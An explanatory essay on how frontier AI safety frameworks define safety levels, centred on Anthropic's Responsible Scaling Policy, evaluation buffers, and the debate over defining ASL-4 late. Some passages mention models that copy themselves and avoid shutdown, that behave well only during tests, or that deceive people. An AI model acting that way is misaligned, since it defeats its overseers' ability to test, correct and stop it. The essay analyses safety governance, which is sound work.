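# Defining AI Safety Levels in Advance or as Capabilities Arrive

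## What a safety level consists of and what can be left for later

An AI safety level is a set of safeguards that a developer must have in place once a model has certain dangerous capabilities. More dangerous capabilities call for a higher level, with stricter safeguards. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduced the term in September 2023 in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), loosely following the biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms in American laboratories. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published broadly similar schemes. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares the schemes of twelve companies that had published theirs by that December. These documents, which contain thresholds, evaluations, safeguards and decision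 rules, are usually called frameworks.

A framework mostly concerns models that nobody has built yet. Whoever writes it can settle all the details in advance or leave some until a model comes close to the capabilities it describes.

Strictly, an AI Safety Level (ASL) is a set of safeguards, and an "ASL-3 model" is a model whose abilities call for the ASL-3 set. People often speak more loosely, as if the level were a property of the model. Anthropic (2023) drew this distinction in a footnote to the first RSP, then allowed the looser usage for convenience.

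### The four parts

Suppose a company called Alder is training a chatbot that may soon be able to help a novice make a pathogen. Alder has to write down which ability worries it, how it will detect that ability, what protections the ability requires, and what it will do if they aren't ready.

The description of the ability is called the capability threshold. It may be only a sentence long, and most of the difficulty is in defining its qualifiers, such as who counts as a novice and how much help is too much. Anthropic's 2025 wording, which METR reproduces, covers people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree. OpenAI measures a model's help against a baseline of the tools that people had in 2021. If Alder instead compared its chatbot with whatever else was available in the year of the test, a rival's careless release would raise the baseline, and Alder's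 unchanged chatbot would stop counting as dangerous. Anthropic excluded other companies' language models from its baseline for this reason. Alder therefore sets its threshold at a model that enables a person with an undergraduate science degree to make and release a pathogen that could kill thousands, where the same person would very probably fail with textbooks and a search engine.

The evaluation comes next. Nobody can test that sentence directly, which would mean giving novices a laboratory, the chatbot and several months to see whether they produce a weapon. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a Carnegie Endowment primer on this kind of policy, describes some substitutes. Alder could have novices attempt the hardest laboratory steps with a harmless stand-in organism, which is informative but slow and expensive. It could have a human expert play the chatbot's part and advise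 novices over a messaging service, then use the transcripts to find out where advice makes a difference and to build quicker tests. Or it could simply ask the chatbot hard questions about biology, which is cheap and is how most evaluations in 2024 worked.

A quick test is much better at showing that a model lacks a dangerous capability than at showing that it has one. If the chatbot can't answer questions that are easier than advising on a weapon, Alder has decent grounds for thinking that it can't advise on a weapon. Alder learns rather little if the chatbot answers them well, since good exam answers don't show that a novice would succeed in the laboratory. Anthropic (2026) described this problem in a post on the third version of its policy. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, and a long laboratory trial also gave an ambiguous result. Even a poor score is good evidence only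 if the testers try hard to bring out what the model can do. A chatbot that refuses to discuss pathogens may still have the knowledge, and someone who stole it could train the refusals away, so Alder has to test the model without its refusals. A test can also overstate the model's ability if the model saw the questions during training and is reciting the answers.

Because tests are imprecise and training continues while people run them, developers want tests that trigger somewhat before a model reaches the threshold. These are called warning-sign evaluations. How early they must trigger depends on how often the developer tests. Anthropic's 2023 figures were a sixfold safety buffer and a test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods and a rough measure of how far a model has advanced. Suppose Alder uses these figures and the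 dangerous ability appears at an effective compute of T. The evaluation should then trigger at T/6. In the worst case, one test comes just short of T/6 and doesn't trigger. The next comes just short of 4 × T/6, or two thirds of T, and triggers while the model is still below the threshold. If Alder tested only after every eightfold increase, that next test could come at about 1.33T, after the dangerous ability had appeared.

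All of this holds only if Alder knows where its test sits relative to T. In an October 2024 review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, because it could not predict buffers with confidence using its techniques. It had relied on observation and rough estimates. The sixfold figure is therefore better read as a target than a measurement.

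The third part is the safeguards. A malicious novice can either use Alder's chatbot through the ordinary product, with some trick to get past its refusals, or get hold of a stolen copy. Anyone who has the model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can undo the refusal training, so Alder needs protections against theft as well as protections on use. It can write either kind as a result, such as "Non-state attackers are unlikely to be able to steal the weights", or as a measure, such as "keep records of what goes in and out for at least 30 days". The 2023 RSP has both sorts. An outsider with access can check whether Alder keeps the records for 30 days, but someone has to judge whether theft is "unlikely". However, Alder can state a result years before anyone knows which measures would achieve it, and the result won't go out of date when attackers find a new trick.

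The last part of a safety level is what the company does if the safeguards are missing. Alder might hold back the release but continue training, or it might also stop training because a dangerous model could do harm even inside the company. OpenAI's framework sets a different threshold for each response. At "High" capability the safeguards must be ready before release, and at "Critical" they must be ready during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. A stopping rule also needs a way to handle false alarms, which again requires judgement. Under the 2023 RSP, if a test was triggered, Anthropic could decide that the test was too sensitive and write a new one, provided it updated the policy before continuing training.

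Together, these parts form an if-then commitment, a promise of the form "if a model can do X, then we will have safeguard Y or stop". If Alder's tests suggest that a model is close to helping a novice make a pathogen, Alder promises to make sure that novices can't get that help from its product and that terrorists can't steal the model. Until it can do both, it will neither release the model nor train it further.

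This kind of promise is attractive because people who disagree about the future can all sign it. Someone who expects the dangerous model next year thinks the promise will soon bring real protections, while someone who thinks the model will never arrive expects to pay only for some testing. The Carnegie Endowment primer adds that a company that forecasts when X will arrive knows by when it must have Y, and can hire accordingly. This works only if Y is written down early enough to hire for.

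### Writing the parts now or later

Alder could write all four parts today, or write some and postpone the rest. Companies have split them in several ways. Magic, a company building AI for coding, published illustrative thresholds but left the tests for later, promising detailed evaluations before it deployed frontier coding models. By METR's count, three of the twelve frameworks (Naver's, Cohere's and NVIDIA's) include deployment safeguards but no capability thresholds. A stopping rule is the easiest part to write early, because "we will pause if we aren't ready" fits any level. But it has no effect until someone has written down what the company must be ready for and what counts as ready.

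Alder can also leave a part half-written. It might commit now to what its safeguards must achieve and describe the measures later, or describe the measures now without committing to them. Anthropic did the latter in October 2024, when it published what it called non-binding descriptions of the safeguards it was building for ASL-3.

Four designs cover most of the choices.

| Design | What the authors write now | What they leave for later | Real instance |
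|---|---|---|---|
| All levels fixed | Thresholds and safeguards for every level | Corrections only | Biosafety levels in laboratories |
| Thresholds only | Thresholds, including distant ones | The safeguards for the distant thresholds | Google DeepMind's 2024 framework |
| Next level only | The current level and the next one | The level after that, due by a stated point | Anthropic's 2023 policy |
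| Argument standard | What the developer must convincingly argue about risk | Which safeguards and tests will support the argument | Anthropic's 2026 policy |

Biosafety can have fixed levels partly because the organisms already exist. When Anthropic borrowed the idea, it pointed out that even the highest biosafety levels cover specific pathogens that people can study today, whereas the higher AI levels concern systems that nobody has built. In 2024, Google DeepMind named its thresholds and listed a range of possible safeguards, but left the choice of safeguards for each threshold to be decided case by case. It said it intended to match them in a later version. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 and promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. It called this approach of defining only the next level in advance "iterative commitments."

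The argument standard changes what a safeguard requirement looks like. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has a threshold for models that help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. For models that cross it, the policy recommends that all developers in the industry make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether through the product or through stolen weights. Anthropic does not promise to follow this recommendation unilaterally. The requirement is the argument itself, though the policy names some measures that it will probably require.

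Engineers call an argument of this kind, set out with its evidence, a safety case. Alder's would start from the claim that releasing the chatbot won't make a novice's attack significantly more likely, and break it into smaller claims that evidence can support. One might be that novices can't get useful advice from the product, and the evidence would be that skilled testers tried for many hours and got none. Another might be that thieves on a terrorist's budget can't reach the weights. A reviewer would then look for gaps, perhaps a version of the product that the testers never tried. A safety case can accompany any of the four designs. OpenAI has named capability levels and also uses safety cases, which its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) includes among the new requirements that slow its releases. Under the argument standard, however, the safety case replaces a list of safeguards, so a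 lot depends on who reads it. Anthropic concedes that developers may differ widely over what counts as a good risk assessment, and it would like third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

### Who holds the pen

For now, each developer writes its own framework, and mostly its own people approve it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees Anthropic created to help oversee the company. The officer also interprets the policy. Since April 2026, the Trust can also request an outside review of the company's risk reports and must approve the choice of reviewers. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models behind the thresholds, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's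 board oversees safety decisions.

All twelve frameworks that METR compared provide for updates, and companies do make them. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's RSP from September 2023 onwards, five of them from 2026. The changes range from small clarifications to complete rewrites. A company can also revise its framework just as a model nears one of its thresholds. In August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising its framework after a model called Astra had neared the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold. A revision at that point might draw on what the company has just learned, or it might relax a rule that has begun to constrain the company, and an outsider can't tell which from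 the timing alone.

Governments have begun to play a small role. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, but the developers set their own thresholds. A regulator with more power has only been proposed. Late in 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for regulators who could block a model's training or release if they found the risks unacceptable (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*).

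When to write each of the four parts is hard to separate from whom to trust with writing and later changing it. If Alder's staff write the safeguards for the pathogen threshold years ahead, they are guessing about a model they have never seen. If they wait until the model is nearly finished, they know far more about it, but they also know what each safeguard will cost and how long it will delay the launch, which may tempt them to choose weaker ones. Anthropic acknowledged this temptation when it explained its 2026 rewrite, saying that it could have defined the safeguards for its higher levels so that compliance was easy, but that it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose. Writing early is only a partial protection, because a company that can amend its framework can also amend what it wrote early. An outsider could make the late decisions without the company's stake in the answer,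 but would need access to the model and enough skill to judge it.

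## Anthropic's 2023 policy: two levels defined, the next one promised

Anthropic's first RSP took effect on 19 September 2023, when Claude 2 was its current model. The document is 22 pages long, and fewer than two of them discuss what ASL-4 might look like. It deals only with catastrophes that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. Anthropic counted an event as a catastrophe if it was on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. People might use a model to cause one, or a model might cause one while acting on its own.

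### What ASL-2 and ASL-3 required

ASL-1 covered systems such as chess programs and the language models of 2018, and it required nothing. Anthropic placed Claude 2 at ASL-2 and thought that other companies' best models probably belonged there too. A model at this level might give someone information about weapons that a search engine wouldn't, but too unreliably to be of much use. Anthropic already met most of the ASL-2 requirements or had promised the White House that July that it would. It had to publish a description of each significant new model, forbid the most harmful uses, train the model to refuse them, run a classifier (a second model that flags harmful requests and answers) and protect the weights against opportunistic thieves. The main new requirement was regular testing for signs of ASL-3.

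A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. It qualified even if the ability emerged only after extra training, as long as that training cost less than 1% as much as the original. Anthropic thought that this amount of training would almost certainly be enough to remove the model's refusals, so refusals couldn't keep a model below ASL-3.

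Anthropic counted this level as defined, but it had not finished defining the misuse half. It was still asking biosecurity experts which attacks to worry about, and planned to use their answers to identify which abilities would make those attacks more likely and which tests would detect those abilities. It published no tests for misuse, and it acknowledged "fundamental uncertainties and disagreements about every layer" of this work.

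The autonomy half was much more concrete. Anthropic would give the model tasks that take a human expert between two and eight hours, with about $1,000 of computing for each attempt. One of the five sample tasks was to build a worm that spreads across a few badly protected machines, and another was to retrain an open model so that it insults anyone who asks about its birthday. The model would get ten tries at each task and pass if it succeeded once, because Anthropic expected developers could easily improve on a 10% success rate. This rule is generous, since a model that succeeds one time in ten will pass a given task about 65% of the time. The evaluation would trigger if the model passed at least half of the tasks.

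Anthropic used this 50% score both to define the dangerous ability, in the body of the policy, and as a warning sign, in the appendix. It had set the warning sign conservatively to leave a buffer below the dangerous ability, but if the same score marks both, there is no buffer. Readers were still arguing about this a year later in the comments on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a LessWrong post about the October 2024 revision. One commenter suggested that the real threshold was half of all possible tasks of that difficulty, and that the five tasks were a sample. This reading makes the text roughly consistent, but the commenter noted that a test made of typical tasks is then a poor warning sign, because it isn't clearly easier than the threshold.

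The ASL-3 safeguards came in two groups with different deadlines. The containment measures had to be in place before Anthropic trained an ASL-3 model, because a dangerous model is worth stealing even before it is released. They included security good enough that states could steal the weights only at significant expense, and terrorists and criminal hackers probably couldn't steal them. Anthropic would also restrict knowledge of its training techniques to staff who needed it.

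The deployment measures had to be in place before anyone used the model, inside the company or outside. In testing, world-class experts working with skilled prompt writers would spend many dozens of hours on each dangerous subject, and they had to fail to get seriously useful help. If customers could retrain the model, or if Anthropic released the weights, the experts had to fail under those conditions too, a requirement Anthropic thought might be impossible to meet. When Anthropic announced the policy, it pointed out that requiring the experts to fail was stricter than only promising to run the tests. Its chief executive told governments in November that passing would take research breakthroughs (Amodei (2023), in *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*).

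Anthropic expected the ASL-3 requirements to become relevant within a year or two and to be hard to meet. It intended them to guide hiring and research immediately, and they seem to have done so. *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2024) reports that around 8% of the company's employees worked in security-related areas by May 2024.

### What Anthropic guessed and promised about ASL-4

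Anthropic wrote that it was too early to define ASL-4 with any confidence, but guessed that a model might belong there if AI had become the main source of national security risk in some major area, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. A model might also qualify if it could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown indefinitely in the real world, though a focused human effort could still stop it, or if its weights would greatly speed up a malicious group's own AI research.

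The safeguards Anthropic guessed ASL-4 would need were more demanding than any in ASL-3. Stealing the weights would have to be prohibitively costly for a state, even one with help from a significant number of Anthropic's employees and from the model itself. Anthropic would need to make an "affirmative case" that the model wouldn't undermine its safety measures or cause a catastrophe on its own, and outside auditors would help verify the safeguards. Anthropic expected the security alone to require new research and several years of planning. It published this non-binding sketch so that it could start preparing, and warned that the final version would probably look very different.

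In the policy's opening pages, Anthropic set a deadline by promising to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". The list of commitments is more exact. There Anthropic promised to "define ASL-4 evaluations before we first train ASL-3 models", and explained in a parenthesis that this meant before continuing training past the point where the ASL-3 evaluations trigger. Those evaluations should trigger while a model is still short of ASL-3, so the deadline falls a little before the level itself. The same rule applied to higher levels, with ASL-5 evaluations due before Anthropic trained an ASL-4 model, and so on.

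These wordings differ slightly in meaning. In a footnote, Anthropic defines an ASL strictly as a set of safeguards, so a promise to define ASL-4 ought to include its safeguards. The detailed commitments cover only the dangerous capabilities and the tests for them. In the announcement, Anthropic promised the safeguards too, saying it had not yet written its ASL-4 measures and was committed to writing them before it reached ASL-3. Amodei told the summit that ASL-4 "must be rigorously defined by the time ASL-3 is reached", which could be read with or without the safeguards. In May 2024 Anthropic restated the promise as one to publish the capabilities that ASL-3 safeguards couldn't handle, along with a process for testing for them, which again leaves out the ASL-4 safeguards.

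The difference matters because a company that has defined only the capabilities and tests knows when it must stop, but not what safeguards to build. On the narrow view, Anthropic could begin training ASL-3 models without any written ASL-4 safeguards, and would need them only when a model showed signs of ASL-4. The narrow view fits the detailed text better and is probably what Anthropic would have held itself to. Even this narrower commitment later became contentious, after Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that a revised policy had ASL-4 thresholds but not the detailed tests.

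### Why Anthropic didn't define every level at once

Anthropic did not define the higher levels in 2023, mainly because nobody had built the systems they describe. It said that if it defined all the levels and their safeguards then, the definitions "would almost certainly not stand the test of time". It expected to learn what ASL-4 should contain from working with ASL-2 and ASL-3 models. Anthropic gave much the same account in 2026, writing that it had found it hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away and had deliberately left the later levels largely undefined.

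Anthropic called the result "building the airplane while flying it". The company had to start following some parts of the policy before anyone could sensibly write others. For instance, it had to test its models for ASL-3 abilities and tighten its security from the start, when it had only guesses about an ASL-4 test. The comparison makes the plan sound more reckless than it was on paper, because Anthropic, unlike a plane's crew in mid-air, could stop training and had promised to if the next part wasn't ready.

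Amodei told the summit that AI's general improvement is predictable because it follows the growth in computing, but that it is very difficult to predict when a model will acquire a particular skill. He compared this to a car industry in which any new car might turn out to have a rocket boost. If he was right, a company writing its policy in 2023 couldn't know whether the first ASL-4 model would be dangerous mainly for its skill in biology, its skill in hacking or its ability to act on its own, and it could easily spend years on safeguards against the wrong danger.

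Anthropic also hoped that waiting would make the work easier. Its announcement mentions using the strongest models of one level to develop safety features for the next. Some of what ASL-4 might need did not exist in 2023, such as a way to show from a model's internal workings that it is unlikely to behave catastrophically. Anthropic could have listed such a method as a requirement without being able to describe it.

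I don't think these reasons all support the same amount of delay.

These are good reasons not to list individual controls years ahead, but weaker reasons not to write down what the controls must achieve. Anthropic made a similar distinction in May 2024, when it said it could commit to defending against non-state attackers without specifying the detailed controls in advance. It also estimated that ASL-4 security would take years to plan, and leaving even the goal open made that planning harder to start.

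### What happens when a test triggers

Anthropic planned to test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including partway through training. It also planned to test every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. If a model crossed a test's threshold, Anthropic would follow a set procedure.

If the containment measures for the next level already existed, staff would make sure that they were active, and training would go on. Otherwise training would pause while Anthropic analysed how dangerous the model really was, with one of these results:

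- **The test was too cautious.** If the model wasn't close to the next level, Anthropic could write a new test and resume training once it had updated the policy.
- **The model was close to the next level.** Training could not resume until Anthropic had defined that level in the policy and put its containment measures in place.
- **The model had already passed the next level.** Anthropic would immediately lock down access to the weights, and its chief executive and head of information security would meet others to decide whether to delete them. A review and a change of policy would follow.

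A separate rule covered a model already on sale that turned out to be more capable than the tests had shown. Anthropic would stop offering it to new customers and check whether existing uses were dangerous. The company thought the buffer would usually make a full withdrawal unnecessary.

Anthropic could put off writing each level for as long as it liked, but the rule for a model close to the next level prevented it from training past a level it hadn't written. If a model in training showed signs of ASL-3, which Anthropic had already defined, training would have to wait until Anthropic finished the containment measures, which included defining ASL-4 capabilities and tests. If a later model showed signs of ASL-4, training would have to wait until Anthropic had written the ASL-4 safeguards and built the ones that protect the weights.

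In the analysis during the pause, someone had to decide whether the test was too cautious or the model was close to the next level. The first conclusion led to a new test, and the second might lead to months of delay. Anthropic did not say who would decide, but it promised to share the test results promptly with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and to have the Responsible Scaling Officer report to both every quarter on any shortcomings.

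### Changing the policy

Because the 2023 policy left later levels undefined, it needed a way to add them. The board had to approve any change after consulting the Trust, but didn't need the Trust's agreement. Anthropic also had to put the change in the public document before acting on it. It expected most changes to be small, such as a new level or a slightly different set of tests.

The same process could also loosen the policy. Removing a safeguard required no more approval than adding one, so the board could in principle amend the pause rule or the promise about ASL-4. Outsiders got notice of changes, since they could compare the old document with the new one.

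Anthropic said it could imagine substantially loosening its restrictions only in an extreme emergency in which a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and Anthropic's own AI might help to stop it. Anthropic would then act only in consultation with governments, and would publish its case as far as possible. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* compares this very narrow exception with the much wider one in the October 2024 revision. Under the revision, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk to the world, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. Anthropic would also admit the overall danger and press the US government to act.

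### How much time the buffer gives

With a sixfold buffer and a test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, the worst case leaves room for only 1.5-fold further growth (6 ÷ 4) when a test first triggers.

Converting this into weeks requires assuming a growth rate. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, it takes 52 × log(1.5) ÷ log(g) weeks to grow 1.5 times. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate growth of about 10 times a year, which they call conservative. They multiply the gains from hardware (1.5 times), investment (2.5 times) and algorithms (3 times), then round down. At that rate, growing 1.5 times takes about nine weeks.

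Other estimates change the answer by a few weeks. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, but this leaves out better algorithms. In 2024 Anthropic estimated 35-fold annual growth for 2018 to 2024, including an informal guess at the gains from techniques applied after the main training. Its 2023 definition of effective compute also counted improvements in fine-tuning, so the higher figure may be closer to what its tests were tracking.

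| Growth per year | Basis | Worst case, 1.5x left | Best case, 6x left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5x | Epoch AI, training compute only | 13 weeks | 58 weeks |
| 10x | Genewein and colleagues | 9 weeks | 40 weeks |
| 35x | Anthropic's 2024 estimate | 6 weeks | 26 weeks |

In the best case, a test falls exactly where it should trigger. If the test is equally likely to fall anywhere in the fourfold interval, on a logarithmic scale, the typical margin is threefold, or about 25 weeks at tenfold growth a year. Anthropic suggested that higher levels might need a test after every doubling, which would make a threefold margin the worst case.

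Yearly averages can also mislead, because companies train models in separate runs, and compute builds up fast during a run. Suppose a 90-day run uses compute at a steady rate and would end at twice the dangerous amount. It would reach two thirds of the dangerous amount on day 30 and the full amount on day 45. If a three-week test began on day 30 and training continued, the model would pass the dangerous amount before anyone had the result.

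Anthropic chose the size of the buffer so that training could safely continue while it ran evaluations. A few weeks may be enough for that, but not for writing a new level and building its safeguards, since the security for ASL-4 might take years. Even the 58 weeks in the table would be too short. The buffer is a margin in compute, which shrinks only while the company keeps training, so only a pause could give Anthropic the time to define the next level and build its safeguards.

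Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, calls the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy. Anthropic had promised to pause scaling, delay new models, or both, whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to comply with the safety procedures. Scaling meant any broad increase in capability, whether from more computing or better algorithms, so Anthropic could not get around a pause by switching from one to the other. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and to keep existing models available to its partners during one. A pause would have no time limit and would end when the safeguards were ready or the board changed the policy's requirements.

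## The 2023–2024 debate over leaving later levels undefined

People criticised the undefined ASL-4 within weeks of Anthropic publishing its policy. Most of the debate took place in October 2023 on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two online forums where people discuss AI risk, and it continued in think-tank papers during 2024. Nearly everyone involved thought AI might cause a catastrophe, and people on both sides said voluntary policies wouldn't be enough. They disagreed about how much a policy was worth if the company hadn't yet written its most important level.

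Several of the people who defended waiting had ties to Anthropic. Evan Hubinger worked there and had helped draft the policy. Paul Christiano, whom METR credits with much of the design of such policies, was one of the first members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Holden Karnofsky had spent months helping get companies to adopt such policies, and disclosed in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that he is married to Anthropic's president. These ties don't make their arguments wrong, but they are relevant because the critics feared that people with a stake in the company would later define the levels left undefined.

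### The case for waiting, and the replies

A week after Anthropic's policy came out, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) by METR, then called ARC Evals, presented such policies as practice for later regulation. METR thought people still had to work out a huge number of details, such as which tests to run, how often to run them and which protections each capability calls for. It argued that companies could try out answers quickly, outsiders could compare and criticise them, and governments could later hire the people who had done the work.

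Karnofsky (2024) made the fullest version of this argument in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. He contrasted AI with nuclear power, where the regulator can estimate risks because it is looking for a limited set of accidents that could damage the reactor core. Anyone estimating the risk of AI-assisted weapons has no dangerous model to examine, no past incidents and no statistics. Karnofsky thought that good answers might not be available until clearly dangerous models existed, when the risk might already be significant, and that mature risk management could take decades. He therefore called the early commitments "a sort of minimum viable product" and wanted companies to treat their policies as they treat their products, by releasing a rough version early and improving it.

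Critics doubted that the rough version would get stricter. Campos (2023), in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, asked for an example of an industry that had substantially raised its ambitions within five years. He could think of aviation, but that had taken decades and many crashes. He wanted AI companies to say openly if they were counting on learning from large accidents or on having decades to learn.

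Karnofsky conceded that companies had published few revisions by the end of 2024. He suggested that critics should worry less about rigour and more about how often companies revise their policies, and whether they list and eventually resolve the main open questions. Tracking open questions seems more useful to me than counting revisions, because a company can revise its policy often and weaken it each time.

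In *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), Hubinger gave a different reason to wait, which is that a definition written too early would be easy to cheat. He thought careful testers could already find out whether a model could do something dangerous if it tried, but nobody could yet reliably find out whether it would try. Early levels need only tests of ability, because a model that can't take over poses no takeover risk, whatever its goals. For a model that might be able to take over, a company has to show that it wouldn't. Hubinger wanted every policy to have "an explicitly empty hole" at this point, which companies would fill once researchers could understand a model well enough to rule out hidden bad intentions.

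For example, Alder could write into its policy today that its researchers must correctly predict the chatbot's answers to 95% of a set of test questions. A chatbot that behaved well only during tests would pass, so Alder could meet the requirement and carry on without understanding the chatbot.

Joe Collman, commenting under Hubinger's post, wanted companies to define the later levels immediately. Where a company couldn't give precise conditions, it should give general ones, along with concrete defaults that were "unreasonably conservative". It could relax a default only after outsiders had reviewed a compelling argument for doing so. He thought waiting would make it look as if a company was choosing the strictest measures that still let it scale, instead of measures that were clearly sufficient.

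Hubinger shared some of Collman's worries but still thought that any definition written in 2023 could be gamed. I think their positions were closer than they sounded. In Hubinger's optimistic scenario, a company can't scale past a gap in its definitions until it has filled it, which is a very conservative default. They differed more over who decides whether the gap has been filled. Collman wanted outside reviewers, while Hubinger hoped that governments would eventually make the new tests mandatory.

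Early rules could also waste effort and lose people's respect. The Carnegie Endowment primer, also by Karnofsky, warned that many of the tests and safeguards in development in 2024 might look ill-conceived a year or two later. METR worried about false alarms, since nobody knew whether tests could catch early signs of danger without going off constantly. If Alder pauses three times because of tests that turn out to be mistaken, its staff will probably take a fourth pause less seriously.

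A commenter on Hubinger's post who was much more pessimistic about Anthropic's policy made a related point from experience in neuroscience. Researchers who study attention measure reaction times and electrical activity in the brain because they know how to, and they publish many papers, but in private they often admit that they have no idea what attention is. The commenter feared that demands for concrete criteria would likewise lead AI safety researchers to measure whatever was easy to measure, and that both they and the public would then think they understood more than they did. This is a reason not to write ASL-4 tests early, but the commenter was just as worried by a plan to fill in the missing details along the way.

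These worries apply less to security. The Carnegie Endowment primer points out that many dangers call for the same safeguards, most importantly strong security for the model weights, and that these safeguards would probably also help against dangers nobody has thought of. For example, Alder might require better security because it fears bioweapons, then discover that hacking is the real problem, and still benefit from the security.

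Companies could also publish a guess about later levels without claiming to understand more than they did. Another commenter under Hubinger's post wanted Anthropic to propose tentative ASL-4 tests, describe its best safety plan using only existing science, and explain why that plan wasn't good enough. Anthropic's sketch of ASL-4 did only part of this.

The last argument for waiting was that companies are more likely to adopt a limited promise. Hubinger observed that companies and governments give up possible future value much more readily than value they already have. A company loses little now by accepting strict conditions on models that nobody has built, whereas an immediate pause would stop work already under way. He also thought early successes would make later ones easier, just as American presidents who get one bill through Congress tend to gain influence for the next.

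I think this is a good argument for making promises early but a poor one for leaving ASL-4 undefined. If companies give up future value more easily than present value, the easiest time to agree on a strict ASL-4 was 2023. Once a model is close to that level, the company will be giving up present value, which by Hubinger's own account it will be less willing to do. To justify leaving ASL-4 undefined, he needs his other argument, that nobody could have written a good definition in 2023.

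Critics also thought a limited promise could do harm. One commenter on Hubinger's post summarised the plan for ASL-4 as asking people to trust that Anthropic would work it out later while it kept scaling, and feared that policymakers would view such policies too favourably. METR edited its own post that October after readers worried that it might seem to present company policies as a good substitute for regulation.

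Campos objected to an exception METR had suggested. It would let a company keep scaling if other developers posed an unacceptable risk and the company had exhausted other ways of preventing it, provided that it openly admitted its own scaling was no longer safe. Campos called this the "white knight clause" and argued that any AI company could use it, because none considers itself the bad one. He acknowledged that Anthropic had adopted only a weaker version.

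A commenter who replied to Campos agreed the existing policies were insufficient, but thought the real disagreement was over whether adopting them now would make better rules easier or harder to get later. He expected many more chances to revise the rules as AI became more important to the economy, and thought Campos must be assuming extremely fast progress. I think this is probably the main crux of the debate, because leaving a level blank is much less dangerous if there will be several good opportunities to fill it.

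### The case for writing early, and the replies

A company gains the most from a weak rule once it has a valuable model that a strict rule would hold back. Campos wanted companies to state in advance how much risk they would accept, partly so that they couldn't change the standard later. He pointed out that Anthropic had already written its ASL-3 safeguards while it was still studying how dangerous such a model might be in biology. He asked whether Anthropic would stop for two years and throw out its definition of ASL-3 if the study produced an alarming number. Given the companies' record, he did not expect them to make ambitious commitments without government intervention.

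Supporters of these policies partly agreed. The Carnegie Endowment's 2024 primer said that nobody should expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities in the long run. It proposed regulation as the solution, but said that prescribing specific commitments by law was probably premature at the time.

A later LessWrong post, *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, proposes that companies recover some of the independence they lose by waiting by acting on the commitments people would have written several years ago. For example, someone in 2020 might have promised to pause if a model appeared to deceive people or pretended to share its developers' aims. The post argues that models have since done such things or come close.

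A defender of late definition could use the same list to argue the opposite, because its early rules would have stopped development over behaviour that had not led to a catastrophe. People may have abandoned such rules because they learned more or because they got used to the behaviour. It is hard to tell afterwards which reason was the real one, and a company that writes its rules late may not know its own reasons.

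Early rules also need some protection against later rewriting. METR asked for a process in which changes would not be rushed or opaque. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano (2023) considered Anthropic's process of board approval and publication much better than nothing because it would at least make any change deliberate, but he wanted effective independent oversight.

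Christiano is hard to place on either side. He praised the requirement to define ASL-4 before scaling past ASL-3, and he thought it very likely (well over 90%) that Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe. But he also thought some protections would take a long time to build and, like Anthropic, expected the ASL-4 safeguards to be especially hard. In his view, "a vague promise to improve safety at some unspecified future time isn't enough".

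One reply is that a company can start building from a sketch like Anthropic's before it has a formal rule. I think a sketch is rather weaker than a rule in practice. If Alder's head of security asks for fifty more engineers, "we can't train the next model without this" is a better reason than "we'll probably need something like this". Another reply is that the company can always pause while it builds. METR even suggested that a policy might commit to an indefinite pause for capabilities that could lead to human extinction. The company would then be safe without early rules, but it would have to keep a promise that could delay it by years.

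Critics also complained that outsiders can't evaluate levels that haven't been defined. Christiano wrote that more clarity about ASL-4 would be a major improvement because people could then examine and debate it. If Anthropic couldn't provide that clarity, he wanted it to describe more concretely how it would decide whether particular tests and safeguards were adequate.

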